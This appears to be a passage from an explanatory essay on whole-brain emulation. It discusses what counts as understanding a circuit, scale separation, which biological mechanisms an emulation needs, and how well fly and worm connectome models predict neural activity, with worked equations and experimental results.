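Emulation also takes money that could fund other research. Fairhall (2021), in *In Silico*, observes that large projects tend to choose goals they can count, such as cubic millimetres mapped or neurons simulated, because progress in answering questions is harder to measure. She would rather fund shared laboratories where many teams could propose experiments. But her own account shows that choosing a definite question isn't enough either. In 2012 the Allen Institute in Seattle launched a large project on how the mouse brain sees. It produced an excellent catalogue of cell types and a large public database of recordings, but she writes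 that how the cells and their connections produce perception is "still elusive".

### Redefining understanding

Viren Jain, who leads connectome research at Google, and Jeff Lichtman of Harvard University question whether the critics are asking for the right kind of explanation. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, argue that millions of years of evolution have filled brains with ingenious adjustments and clumsy fixes, which makes them hard to reduce to a simple model that a person could grasp. Scientists have had the worm's connectome for about forty years and still have no grand synthesis of its genes, wiring and behaviour. Jain and Lichtman therefore propose judging how well scientists understand a circuit by whether they can:

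- simulate its activity accurately under varied inputs or in disease
- predict what will change if someone silences particular neurons, cuts connections or alters the strength of synapses
- generate artificial connectomes that are statistically, and perhaps functionally, indistinguishable from real ones

This improves on Blue Brain's position in 2009, because a model can clearly fail such tests. If scientists adopt the first two, a successful emulation counts as understanding by definition, and the opacity objection no longer applies.

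Whether simulating a microprocessor amounts to understanding it depends on the definition of understanding. The simulated chip does very well on the first two tests, since it reproduces the activity of every transistor and shows what happens when any of them fails. Jonas and Kording still concluded that they were far from understanding it. They wanted a description in terms of parts such as registers and adders that would let a student design a different chip to do the same job.

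Which definition is better depends on the purpose. A surgeon planning an epilepsy operation needs to know what will happen if she removes a piece of tissue, and an accurate model may be enough for that. An engineer who wants to use one of the brain's methods in a new machine needs more than prediction, because she must know which features produce the result and which are accidents of biology.

The third test comes closer to what the engineer wants, because a program that generates realistic connectomes must have captured some of the regularities in real ones. But it might do this without giving anyone a list of the rules, just as a language model can write grammatical sentences without providing a grammar. A generated circuit can also look realistic without computing anything useful.

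Jain and Lichtman hope that connectomes will inspire AI systems that need less energy and data. They mention recurring circuit patterns, economical wiring and the structures behind learning, and expect machine learning to help find them. It may well help, but a person or program would then have to work out what each pattern does and show that it is useful outside a brain. To do that, scientists still need the kind of understanding that the new definition sets aside.

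Their more practical answer to the circularity objection is to train software to estimate what a wiring map leaves out, such as synapse strengths, from partial recordings of the same tissue. They propose this as a way to replace some assumptions with measurements and others with estimates that researchers can test on new recordings. This would reduce the problem, but an estimate that fits the recordings may still be wrong.

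### What full access to a copy adds

Supporters of emulation can also answer the opacity objection by pointing out that researchers could inspect and alter every part of a copy. Jonas and Kording had this access to their chip, but that wasn't enough for them to understand how it worked, partly because there are so many possible experiments. The chip's 3,510 transistors form about 6.2 million pairs, and the neurons in a fly's brain form about 9.7 billion. Researchers can't try every combination, so they still need a theory to choose which experiments to do.

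But Jonas and Kording limited themselves to experiments that biologists can do on animals. They could in principle have used the same copy to run a program that only added numbers, and looked for the transistors it needed. Nobody knows how to program a brain, so researchers could not instruct a brain emulation to add, but they could isolate a single process in it far better than in an animal. An emulation would not by itself explain how the brain works, but it would be much easier to study than a brain.

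Full access doesn't remove the circularity, because a wrong assumption in the model would still mislead researchers about the brain. Engineers may not mind, since a change that let the model learn from half as much data would be useful whether or not any real brain works that way. But then they don't need a faithful copy, and they already have complete access to artificial networks far more capable than any brain model so far.

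## How much biological detail an emulation needs

Builders who can't include every detail of a brain have to choose which features to copy. If they leave out one that matters, the model will have errors that its other parts can't correct.

### Scale separation

An emulation can safely leave out small-scale detail only if the brain has scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour can be modelled without tracking the smaller scales. A laser has this property, since equations for the light alone are enough. So does a computer, which is why an emulator of an old games console can keep track of ones and zeros and ignore the electric currents that carry them. A turbulent fluid lacks scale separation because swirls of many sizes constantly affect one another, leaving no gap between scales where a modeller can stop.

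In the notation used to define emulation, x is a brain's full state, f its update rule and I its input. Let c(x) be a coarser description, such as the voltage of every neuron without the positions of the molecules. The scales separate if there is a rule F for which

c(f(I, x)) ≈ F(I, c(x))

in every state the brain is likely to enter. The next coarse state then depends only on the present coarse state and the input. If the condition fails, two brains with the same coarse state and the same input can go on to do different things, and no model at that level can predict which will do what.

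Sandberg and Bostrom consider emulation infeasible without scale separation, because builders would have to keep trying at finer levels of detail, if necessary down to the atoms. Researchers could still build useful models of particular phenomena.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the cut-off might lie at the synapse, where a simple formula could replace the detailed chemistry, or between single molecules and their concentrations. They think it less likely that a model could treat small columns of cortex as single units. Experimenters have changed an animal's decision in a sensory task by stimulating one neuron, so a model that tracks only the average activity of large groups of neurons would miss some events that affect behaviour.

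Scale separation may also hold in some conditions and fail in others. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) examines models of how the effects of receptors spread through neurons and local populations to the whole brain. At each step, the models replace finer detail with a formula for average behaviour that is valid only within a limited range. The paper therefore recommends testing each step separately, and testing the models outside the conditions they were calibrated for.

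### What experts expect

Sandberg and Bostrom's report lists eleven levels of detail for an emulation. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the report, participants generally favoured levels 4 to 6, which range from spiking networks down to the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9, which describe protein complexes, but later ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once researchers understood the basics.

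The same report gives informal estimates for features that simple models leave out.

| Feature | How likely an emulation is to need it | Difficulty of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term changes in synapses | Very likely | Minor |
| Neuromodulators not yet discovered | Very likely | Minor |
| Ion channels not yet discovered | Very likely | Minor |
| Chemicals that drift between cells | Somewhat likely | Medium |
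| New neurons and remodelled branches | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Glial cells | Possible | Minor |
| Electric fields between neighbouring neurons | Possible | Medium |
| Quantum computation | Very unlikely | Profound |

Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still called the choice of details "a central, unresolved question", but they defined a minimal brain emulation as one with compartment models of neurons, interacting neuromodulators, and synapses that can grow and disappear. This definition is a cautious choice, and experiments might show that some of these features are unnecessary.

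### Dendrites

Compartment models, which can represent separate dendrites, give each piece of a neuron its own voltage. For piece i,

C dVᵢ/dt = g(E − Vᵢ) + Σⱼ gᵢⱼ(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ

where C is the capacity of the membrane to hold charge. The first term on the right is a leak that pulls the voltage Vᵢ towards its resting value E. The second is the current from neighbouring pieces, and Iᵢ is the current through synapses and other channels. With only one piece and a threshold for spikes, the equation describes a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. With many pieces, location matters, because NMDA receptors let two active synapses on the same branch strengthen each other's effect.

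In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London trained artificial neural networks to copy two simulated neurons. The first was an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, and a network with a single hidden unit predicted its spikes to the millisecond. The second, a compartment model of a large pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, was much harder to copy. Ordinary fully connected networks failed, but a network that also processed the timing of the inputs succeeded with seven layers of 128 units and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage.

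The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), adds that the network worked on inputs very different from its training data. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the team's research centre, equates one cortical neuron with 600 to 900 simple artificial ones. Human neurons may be more complex still. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 follow-up, reports that networks of every depth tested copied a model of a human cell less accurately than a model of the corresponding rat cell. The human cell has larger dendrites, and its NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage.

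These results are good evidence that an integrate-and-fire neuron cannot replace a detailed pyramidal cell under all inputs. They are weaker evidence that an emulation needs compartments because, as ELSC acknowledges, the brain may not use everything its neurons can do. The trained network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the compartment model, so builders might be able to reproduce the effect of dendrites on spikes without simulating the dendrites. But Beniaguev and colleagues tested only spikes and the voltage at the cell body. If synapses learn from the voltage on their own branch, the network would have to reproduce that voltage too.

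### Gap junctions

Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, studied what these direct electrical links contribute when a worm switches between crawling forwards and backwards. Their model contains 15 core neurons and takes the activity of 112 others from recordings. The activity x of core neuron i follows

τ dxᵢ/dt = fᵢ(xᵢ) + β Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ max(0, xⱼ)

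Here τ sets the speed of change, and fᵢ describes the neuron on its own, which tends to settle at either high or low activity. The middle term is the effect of gap junctions, with β and the W's setting their strength. The last term is the effect of chemical synapses, which act only when the sending neuron is active and excite or inhibit depending on the sign of A.

With both gap junctions and chemical synapses, the model switched at irregular intervals, much as real worms do. Without gap junctions, the neurons still switched sharply but not together, while removing the chemical synapses left them synchronised but without clear switches. This follows partly from the equation, because its gap-junction term always pulls connected neurons towards the same activity. The results still suggest that a worm model with only one kind of connection would fail in a recognisable way.

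### Neuromodulators and neuropeptides

Many signals in the brain travel outside synapses. Neurons release neuromodulators, including small proteins called neuropeptides, that drift to other cells and act on any with the right receptors. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators in 2008 and expected researchers to find more. They thought modeling all the interactions of neuromodulators was probably crucial, because these chemicals affect mood, learning and perception.

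The most direct evidence comes from worms. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded. They tested 23,433 pairs in 113 animals and found reliable connections in 1,310. They then repeated the experiment in 18 mutants that lack UNC-31, a protein neurons use to release neuropeptides and some other modulators, and found a smaller proportion of connected pairs. In 53 pairs, the signal was present in normal worms and reliably absent in mutants, which suggests that it travelled entirely outside synapses. These signals were about as fast as the rest, and some took less than a second.

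However, *The exocytosis regulator complexin controls spontaneous synaptic vesicle release*, a 2025 study, found that losing UNC-31 also weakens ordinary synapses. A different mutation that prevents most neuropeptides from maturing did not have this effect, so the weakening can't be due only to missing peptides. Some of the 53 signals may therefore have travelled through chains of ordinary synapses that the loss of UNC-31 weakened. The evidence for peptide signalling is stronger for a neuron called RID, which has few outgoing connections. Three types of neuron that responded to RID in normal worms have receptors for its peptides, and their responses were weak or absent in worms without UNC-31.

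Researchers have also begun to map where such signalling is possible. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines data on which neurons make each peptide and which have a matching receptor, and describes a dense, decentralised network. De La Cruz Rothenfusser, Yáñez-Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *Dense and distributed neuropeptide network in the nerve net of Hydra vulgaris*, used genetic data to study peptide signalling in a much simpler animal, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish. These maps show which cells could communicate, but not when they do or how strongly. A map of one species also can't simply be reused for a related one. *Divergence in neuronal signaling pathways despite conserved neuronal identity among Caenorhabditis species* found that 2% to 8% of the peptide connections in three kinds of worm were unique to one species.

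Neuropeptide signals may not act as quickly in people as they do in worms. Peptides have to diffuse, and Randi and colleagues point out that larger brains may limit how fast and how far they act. *Organization of neuropeptide systems in the human brain* (2026) describes peptide signalling as slower than synaptic transmission, but with widespread, long-lasting effects. A model of a human brain that leaves out peptide signalling might predict the next few hundred milliseconds of activity quite well and still be wrong about sleep or pain.

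### Glial cells

Researchers long thought that glial cells, the brain cells other than neurons, mainly supported and fed the neurons. Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, found that one type, astroglia, helps larval zebrafish decide when to give up. They held each fish in gel with its tail free, above a moving pattern. At first the pattern responded to the fish's swimming as if the fish were making progress. When the researchers turned off this feedback, the fish struggled harder and then stopped swimming for tens of seconds.

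Both responses begin when neurons release norepinephrine, a neuromodulator linked to arousal. Norepinephrine quickly promotes swimming, but it also raises calcium levels in astroglia, which release ATP. Enzymes outside the cells turn the ATP into adenosine, which activates neurons that suppress swimming. These extra steps make the suppression slower than the promotion.

Several experiments support this sequence. When the team gave astroglia a pump that removes calcium, the fish spent less time passive. Activating astroglia released ATP even after a drug had silenced the neurons. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, made the fish less likely to give up but no less likely to struggle. Caffeine has other effects, but a more specific blocker of one adenosine receptor gave a similar result.

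Mammals have a related mechanism. *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior*, a 2025 review, describes how norepinephrine causes astrocytes, the mammalian counterpart, to release ATP or adenosine, which weakens synapses in the hippocampus. *Mechanisms and Functional Outcomes of Astrocytic Ca2+ Signaling* (2026) reports that norepinephrine raises calcium levels in astrocytes across large areas of the brain at once, which links astrocytes to arousal and attention.

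In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom rated glial cells only as a "possible" requirement. The fish experiments strengthen the case for including them, at least in a model that must reproduce changes in behaviour over many seconds. But they don't show that an emulation must copy every glial cell in detail. A few equations that calculate adenosine levels from norepinephrine levels, with a suitable delay, might be enough for this behaviour. Glial signals also change over seconds, so a model could update them much less often than spikes.

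### Plasticity

A model with fixed synapses can't form new memories. Brains change in several ways, and how many of these changes a model must reproduce depends partly on how long it has to run.

| Change | Typical timescale |
|---|---|
| Temporary strengthening or weakening of a synapse | Tens of milliseconds up to minutes |
| Lasting change in a synapse's strength | Minutes to hours |
| Growth or loss of the protrusions that carry synapses | Hours to days |
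| Birth of new neurons, rare in the adult cortex | More than a week |
| Growth or retraction of dendrite branches | Months |

Temporary changes in synaptic strength matter even in a short simulation. Suppose a synapse releases half of its available neurotransmitter at each spike. If it has no time to refill, four quick spikes release 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25% of the original store, while a model with a fixed strength would give four equal responses. Models can represent these changes with one to three extra variables per synapse.

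Sandberg and Bostrom think builders could leave out the growth of new neurons if the emulation has to be faithful for only a few days. Lasting changes in synapses are harder to leave out, because an emulation at Sandberg and Bostrom's species-generic level must learn as the animal does. These changes are also hard to model without other brain signals. *The emerging role of astrocytes in spatial cognition, action and Alzheimer's disease* (2026) describes astrocyte signals that promote plasticity in the hippocampus, and dopamine also affects learning. A learning rule that uses only the activity of the two connected neurons could therefore strengthen the wrong synapses.

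### Chaos, noise and the right kind of variability

Even a model with every relevant mechanism could not predict a brain exactly for long. In a chaotic system, small errors grow roughly exponentially. If errors double every T seconds, a starting error ε reaches a size Δ after

t = T log₂(Δ/ε)

If errors in a model's starting state double every 50 milliseconds, measuring that state a thousand times more precisely would keep the model accurate for only another half second, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Random events inside cells add further differences between the model and the brain. For example, some processes in synapses involve so few molecules that chance affects the outcome.

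An emulation can still meet Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard, under which it only has to behave as the original brain might have. Researchers could check this by running the model and recording the animal many times under the same conditions, then comparing the results. Similarly, a good climate model gives the right number of wet afternoons even though forecasters cannot say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year.

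This standard is hard to apply because nobody knows what kind of variability a brain has. When Randi and colleagues activated the same worm neuron repeatedly, the response of a second neuron often varied in size and timing, and sometimes changed from excitation to inhibition. They suggest that the causes include the worm's internal state, its recent history and differences between individuals. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that ordinary random numbers could replace the brain's noise unless it contained important "hidden variables", and they saw no evidence for any. But an unmeasured neuromodulator would act as a hidden variable in a model that left it out.

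Suppose worms reverse one time in ten when researchers activate a certain neuron. If the variation is due to noise, a model that reverses at random one time in ten is correct. If worms reverse only when they are hungry, and they are hungry a tenth of the time, the same model gives the right average but the wrong prediction for both hungry and well-fed worms.

Modellers have explained the worm's irregular switches of direction in different ways. Morrison and Young cite one earlier model that produces them through built-in randomness and another that produces them through chaos, without randomness. In their own model, varying input from other neurons causes them. All three mechanisms can produce irregular switching, so matching its overall statistics won't show which one is right.

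Silencing the inputs to the core neurons in a living worm could help show whether the switching depends on those inputs or on built-in randomness. Without input, the core neurons in Morrison and Young's model settle into a steady state, whereas a model with built-in randomness would keep switching. The experiment would also address a weakness of Morrison and Young's model, which treats the recorded inputs as independent of the core neurons. In a real worm, the core neurons send signals back to many of those input neurons, so the recordings may already contain traces of the switching that the model is supposed to explain.

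### Removing one mechanism at a time

The best way to find out whether an emulation needs a mechanism is to remove it from a model that works. This is easiest in a small animal, where Zanichelli and colleagues hope to collect nearly complete data. The experiment would have four steps:

1. Fit a model with all the candidate mechanisms to some of the animal's recordings. Check that it predicts the rest, including what happens when researchers silence or activate chosen neurons.
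2. Remove one mechanism and fit the model again, so that the remaining parts have a chance to compensate.
3. Test the reduced model on the same recordings and note which predictions fail.
4. Block the mechanism in living animals, switch it off in the full model without refitting, and compare the results.

The third step tests whether the model needs the mechanism, and the fourth tests whether the full model represents it correctly. For example, a model of the zebrafish that give up might lack glial cells but learn to reproduce the pause with a slow group of inhibitory neurons. It would pass a test of normal behaviour but fail to predict how the fish respond to caffeine, because it has no adenosine signalling for caffeine to block.

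Whether a mechanism counts as necessary therefore depends on what the model has to predict. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, found the same for neurons when they removed them from fly simulators based on connectomes. For each of two tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit in a walking simulator that could still do the task. Apart from the input and output neurons, which they always kept, the two circuits contained 11 neurons between them and shared three. Allowing a larger error also let different circuits count as good enough.

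Removing mechanisms singly can miss cases where two can replace each other. Mahdavi and colleagues measure this for neurons, and the same formula works for mechanisms. Let D₀ be the error of the full model, D_a and D_b its errors without mechanism a or b, and D_ab its error without both. Then

γ = D_ab + D₀ − D_a − D_b

If removing either mechanism alone adds one percentage point of error but removing both adds 30, γ is 28 points, and anyone who tested them only separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. There are far too many combinations of neurons to test them all, but the five mechanisms described above give only 32 versions of a model, so researchers could test every one.

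Researchers would also have to decide what counts as removing a mechanism. Setting a neuromodulator to zero could stop a circuit working, while holding it at its average level would show whether changes in that level matter. *FlyHack* (2026) found that conclusions about mechanisms in a model of fly vision depended on the type of intervention and the trained version of the model used. A mechanism should therefore count as necessary only if removing it causes similar failures in several models that fit the recordings about equally well.

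No whole-brain model has yet passed this demanding first step, and most leave out neuromodulators, so they cannot be used to test the effect of removing them. Results from small animals may also mislead people who model larger brains. Peptides can spread quickly through a worm's tiny head, and human dendrites seem to be more complex than a rat's. A model of the human brain based on worms and flies could therefore include fast peptide signals that the human brain hardly uses, and leave out dendritic effects it depends on.

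## Whether a wiring diagram is enough to predict brain activity

Researchers can now map the wiring of a whole fly brain, but they can't yet measure the properties of every neuron. If wiring alone determined how a brain behaves, emulation would mostly require scanning. The evidence so far is mixed. Models built from the fly's connectome have correctly predicted which neurons take part in several simple behaviours, while a similar model of the worm did badly at predicting how its neurons respond to one another.

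### What the map leaves out

Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome doesn't show the exact strength of a synapse, the delay before a signal takes effect, or a neuron's own electrical properties, such as how much input it needs before it fires. It can also be unclear whether a connection excites or inhibits. Randi and colleagues give the example of the worm neuron AFD, which has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with the neurotransmitter glutamate but excites it through a neuropeptide. The electron microscope images of the fly brain don't reveal gap junctions either.

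Modellers fill these gaps with measurements from other experiments, fitted values or guesses. The simplest common approach uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. In the version that Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, each neuron's voltage v follows

T dv/dt = g − (v − E),  τ dg/dt = −g

Here E is the resting voltage and g is the input still acting on the neuron. The constant T sets how quickly the voltage leaks away, and τ sets how quickly the input fades. When a connected neuron fires, g jumps by

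w = s × n × W

where n is the number of synapses between the two neurons, s is +1 for an excitatory connection and −1 for an inhibitory one, and W is the effect of a single synapse. If v reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and v returns to E. Of all these quantities, the wiring map supplies only n.

In the fly model, E is −52 millivolts, the threshold is −45, T is 20 milliseconds, τ is 5 milliseconds and W is 0.275 millivolts. Suppose a resting neuron receives one excitatory spike through 100 synapses. Then g jumps to 27.5 millivolts, and t milliseconds later the voltage has risen by

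v − E = (27.5/3)(e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

This rise in voltage peaks at 4.3 millivolts after about 9 milliseconds. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so the neuron does not fire. If a second identical spike arrives 10 milliseconds after the first, the combined rise exceeds 7 millivolts and the neuron fires. If the second spike arrives 20 milliseconds after the first, the combined rise peaks at 6.5 millivolts and the neuron does not fire.

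If real synapses are 30% weaker than the modeller assumed, two spikes 10 milliseconds apart raise the voltage by only 5.5 millivolts. The neuron that fired in the model then stays silent in the animal, even though the wiring is the same in both.

### A fly brain made of identical neurons

Shiu and colleagues applied these equations to 127,400 neurons from the fly connectome and gave every neuron the same electrical properties. They labeled neurons as excitatory or inhibitory based on software predictions of which neurotransmitter each one uses. They took the constants from earlier studies, except for W, the strength of one synapse. They fitted W to a single feeding response, choosing a value so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made a motor neuron called MN9 fire at roughly 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding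 organ.

No neuron in the model fires without stimulation. The team activated neurons that sense sugar, water or bitter substances, a less understood group of taste neurons called Ir94e, and 147 touch-sensitive antennal neurons that make a fly groom itself. They also activated or silenced neurons further along the pathways. They then compared the results with experiments on real flies, some new and some earlier.

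| Test | What the model predicted | What happened in flies |
|---|---|---|
| Activate each of 106 cell types | 11 types extend the proboscis and 95 don't | 10 of the 11 did, and so did 4 of the 95 |
| Check ten cell types known to respond to sugar and trigger feeding | All ten respond, and eight trigger feeding | All ten do both |
| Silence neurons while offering water | Six types matter and five don't | Five of the six mattered, and so did one of the five |
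| Activate Ir94e neurons while offering sugar | They suppress feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar | They did |
| Activate two groups of antennal neurons | Only one group strongly excites a key grooming neuron | Only that group did |

The Ir94e result is impressive because researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to food. The grooming result shows why a simulation can do better than counting synapses. Both groups of antennal neurons connect directly to the grooming neuron, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78. In the model, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect. Nobody had tested this explanation in flies when the paper appeared.

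In all, the team tested 164 predictions, and 91% were correct. Accuracy was 84% without the largest test, which was easier because most of the 106 cell types in it caused no movement. A model that predicted no movement for every type would have been right 87% of the time. Shiu's model was right for 95% of the types and identified 10 of the 14 that did cause movement.

The wiring clearly contributed to this success. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, activating the sugar neurons drove MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation that used the correct strengths. The results depended less on W than the single-neuron example might suggest. Raising W by 30% reduced overall accuracy to 88%, and lowering it by 30% reduced accuracy to 85%, although the team adjusted the sensory input to compensate.

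Other assumptions mattered more. Glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, and the team assumed it inhibits them. When they assumed instead that it excites them, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding in the model. The model also missed a cell type called Phantom, which may trigger feeding by silencing a neuron that normally holds the feeding circuit back. In the model that neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it does nothing. It failed too on a cell type that seems to rely on neuropeptides.

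Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate and prefer to look at broad differences between conditions. Their results are good evidence that wiring and neurotransmitter type can show which neurons matter in a short path from sensation to movement. They are much weaker evidence that wiring can predict activity from moment to moment, which an emulation must do.

Flies may also be an unusually favourable case. Mineault notes that fly brains are wired much alike from one individual to the next, and that wiring drives much of their function, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. According to *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, an analysis of the same animal's wiring, the brain's activity is best described as that of small, largely independent groups of neurons. If that is right, researchers could model a feeding circuit quite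 well while getting much of the rest of the brain wrong. But the analysis relies on a simplified model of how signals spread, and it recommends checking the result with experiments that stimulate neurons.

### Finding the missing values by training

Real neurons aren't identical, so a single constant can't be right for all of them. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, let cell types differ and used a task to find the missing values. They reasoned that if the circuit's wiring and purpose are known, few settings of the remaining properties will make it work.

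They modelled the pathways behind the fly's eye that detect motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. Many of the real neurons there signal through smooth voltage changes instead of spikes, so the model's neurons do too. In simplified form, the voltage V of neuron i follows

Tᵢ dVᵢ/dt = Eᵢ − Vᵢ + Σⱼ sᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ nᵢⱼ max(0, Vⱼ) + input

The synapse counts n come from electron microscopy, and the signs s come from data on neurotransmitters and receptors. The unknowns are each neuron's speed T and resting level E, and the strength a of one synapse. Neurons of the same type share T and E, and all connections between the same two types share a. This leaves 734 numbers to estimate, compared with well over a million without the connectome.

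Lappalainen and colleagues showed the network video clips and trained it with backpropagation until a second, smaller network could estimate from its activity how each part of the image was moving. The smaller network received the activity from only one instant at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself. The training used no recordings of brain activity.

The team trained 50 versions from the same wiring and compared them with the results of 26 earlier studies. Researchers already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light or to darkness, and the typical prediction across the 50 versions was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5, the best-known motion detectors in the fly's eye, respond most to motion in a particular direction, and that the cells feeding into them do not. Some predictions were wrong, including the best group of models' prediction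 of how an input cell called Tm4 responds to brief flashes.

The model needed both the wiring and the training to predict activity well. It still separated cells that respond to light from those that respond to dark when it had the correct wiring but random values for the unknowns, but it did poorly on the direction of motion. It also predicted activity poorly when it was trained with only a coarse map of which cell types connect.

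Training on the task did not always determine how a model predicted a cell would respond. T4c, a type of T4 cell, responds to upward motion. It correctly preferred upward motion in some of the 50 models, but preferred downward motion in others and had no preference in the rest. The three groups had average task errors of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the correct group's error was less than half a percent lower than that of the group with the opposite preference. When the team kept only the models with the correct T4c response, those models also correctly predicted the light and dark preferences of two of T4c's input types, so one measurement removed much of the ambiguity.

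This method suits motion vision because researchers already know what the circuit does. For most parts of most brains, they don't know the function, or know only one of several. The model also doesn't represent any individual fly, because its wiring was assembled from separate pieces of tissue and repeated across the eye.

In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) tries to infer what cells do from their wiring. He predicts that six types of cell in the fly's visual system help it see shapes, and that they respond to the orientation of what the fly is looking at. Experimenters can test this by recording from the cells. If such predictions usually prove correct, researchers could use a connectome to choose the tasks for training a model of it.

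### Forty years with the worm's map

The worm ought to be easier than the fly, because it has only 302 neurons and its connectome dates from 1986. The original map had gaps, especially in the nerve cord along the belly. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, earlier attempts to complete it assumed without good reason that some neurons were representative of others. Later maps filled in much of what was missing, but no one has produced a convincing emulation of the worm.

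The open-source project OpenWorm set out in 2011 to build a complete digital worm. Its volunteers have produced a simulated body with muscles, as well as software for running models of the nervous system, but they have not produced a worm whose simulated neurons generate the animal's normal range of behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues write that newer worm models reproduce specific behaviours, but that inferring function directly from structure is still an unsolved problem.

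In the most direct test, Randi and colleagues compared the responses they had measured between pairs of neurons in the worm's head with the predictions of a model based on the connectome. The model took the strength of each connection from synapse counts and its sign from gene expression, and used standard assumptions about timing. It included indirect routes, because a signal can reach a neuron through several others.

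The model got some broad patterns right. Pairs of neurons that it predicted would have strong links tended to show larger responses, and neurons separated by fewer steps in the wiring were more likely to affect each other. But it predicted the size of the responses very poorly. Its R² score was below 0, which means that guessing the average response every time would have been more accurate.

The researchers then let a computer choose the best strength and sign for every connection on the map, without adding any new connections. The fit improved but remained poor. It was somewhat better in mutant worms that release fewer neuropeptides, which suggests that signals outside the wiring caused part of the error. Many pairs of neurons also showed no detectable response to each other despite having direct synapses between them.

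The measured responses also predicted which neurons would be active together in a resting worm better than the connectome did. Synapse counts alone predicted this badly, the wiring-based model did somewhat better, and a simulation built from the measured responses did best.

The experiment also had weaknesses, since the worms were immobilised and the genetic changes that made the measurements possible left them sluggish. Some of the disagreement could come from the model's assumptions about timing rather than the wiring map. But those assumptions probably don't explain all of it, because some neurons responded strongly to a cell with which they had almost no wired connection.

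The fly and worm studies ran different tests, so their results don't show that connectomes work for flies but not for worms. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about a few well-studied circuits, while Randi and colleagues asked how large the response would be in thousands of pairs of neurons. Nobody has run the second kind of test on a whole fly brain. The worm may also be harder to model than its size suggests, because most of its neurons don't spike and neuropeptides can cross its small head quickly.

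### Many circuits with the same rhythm

Even with a complete wiring map and good recordings, there may be more than one way to fill in the missing values, because very different internal settings can produce the same output. Neuroscientists call this parameter degeneracy.

The classic demonstration comes from a small group of neurons that controls muscles in a lobster's stomach. These neurons produce a steady rhythm in which three kinds of cell fire bursts in turn. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified version with three neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero up to a level strong enough to dominate the receiving cell, and used five or six versions of each neuron. Simulating every combination meant running

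5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000

different circuits. They then compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 features of the rhythm such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. A simulated circuit passed if all 15 features fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average.

Only 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%, matched the rhythm, but they varied widely. They included all 150 combinations of neuron versions, and six of the seven synapses could take any strength tested, including zero. The seventh nearly always had to be weak. When the team looked for circuits within 10% of one specific rhythm on all 15 features, they still found hundreds, and most of the synapse strengths still covered the whole range.

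*When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) reports a similar result for a different set of models of this circuit. The models produced closely matched rhythms even though 7 of their 15 parameters each spanned more than 94% of the allowed range.

Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulated circuits can show that real ones vary so widely. This is a fair objection, because a setting that works in a computer may never occur in a lobster. But Prinz and colleagues could also point to measurements of real cells, in which the electrical currents of the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals. For someone building an emulation, it hardly matters how many of the settings exist in nature, because recordings that fit several settings equally well can't show which one is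 right.

For example, suppose neuron A excites neuron B with strength p, and B excites neuron C with strength q. If activity multiplies along the chain, then B = pA and C = pqA. A connectome shows the chain but not p or q. Suppose recordings show that C's activity is 6 whenever A's is 1.

| p | q | C when A is at 1 | C when A is at 2 | B when A is at 1 | C if researchers set B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
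| 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 1 | 6 |

The three versions give the same results however strongly A is active, so recording A and C for longer would not help. They give different results when someone activates B directly. A model with the wrong p and q would therefore pass every test of normal activity but wrongly predict the effect of stimulating B. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes how perturbations, such as injecting current into a cell, can also expose differences between more realistic circuits that otherwise seem identical.

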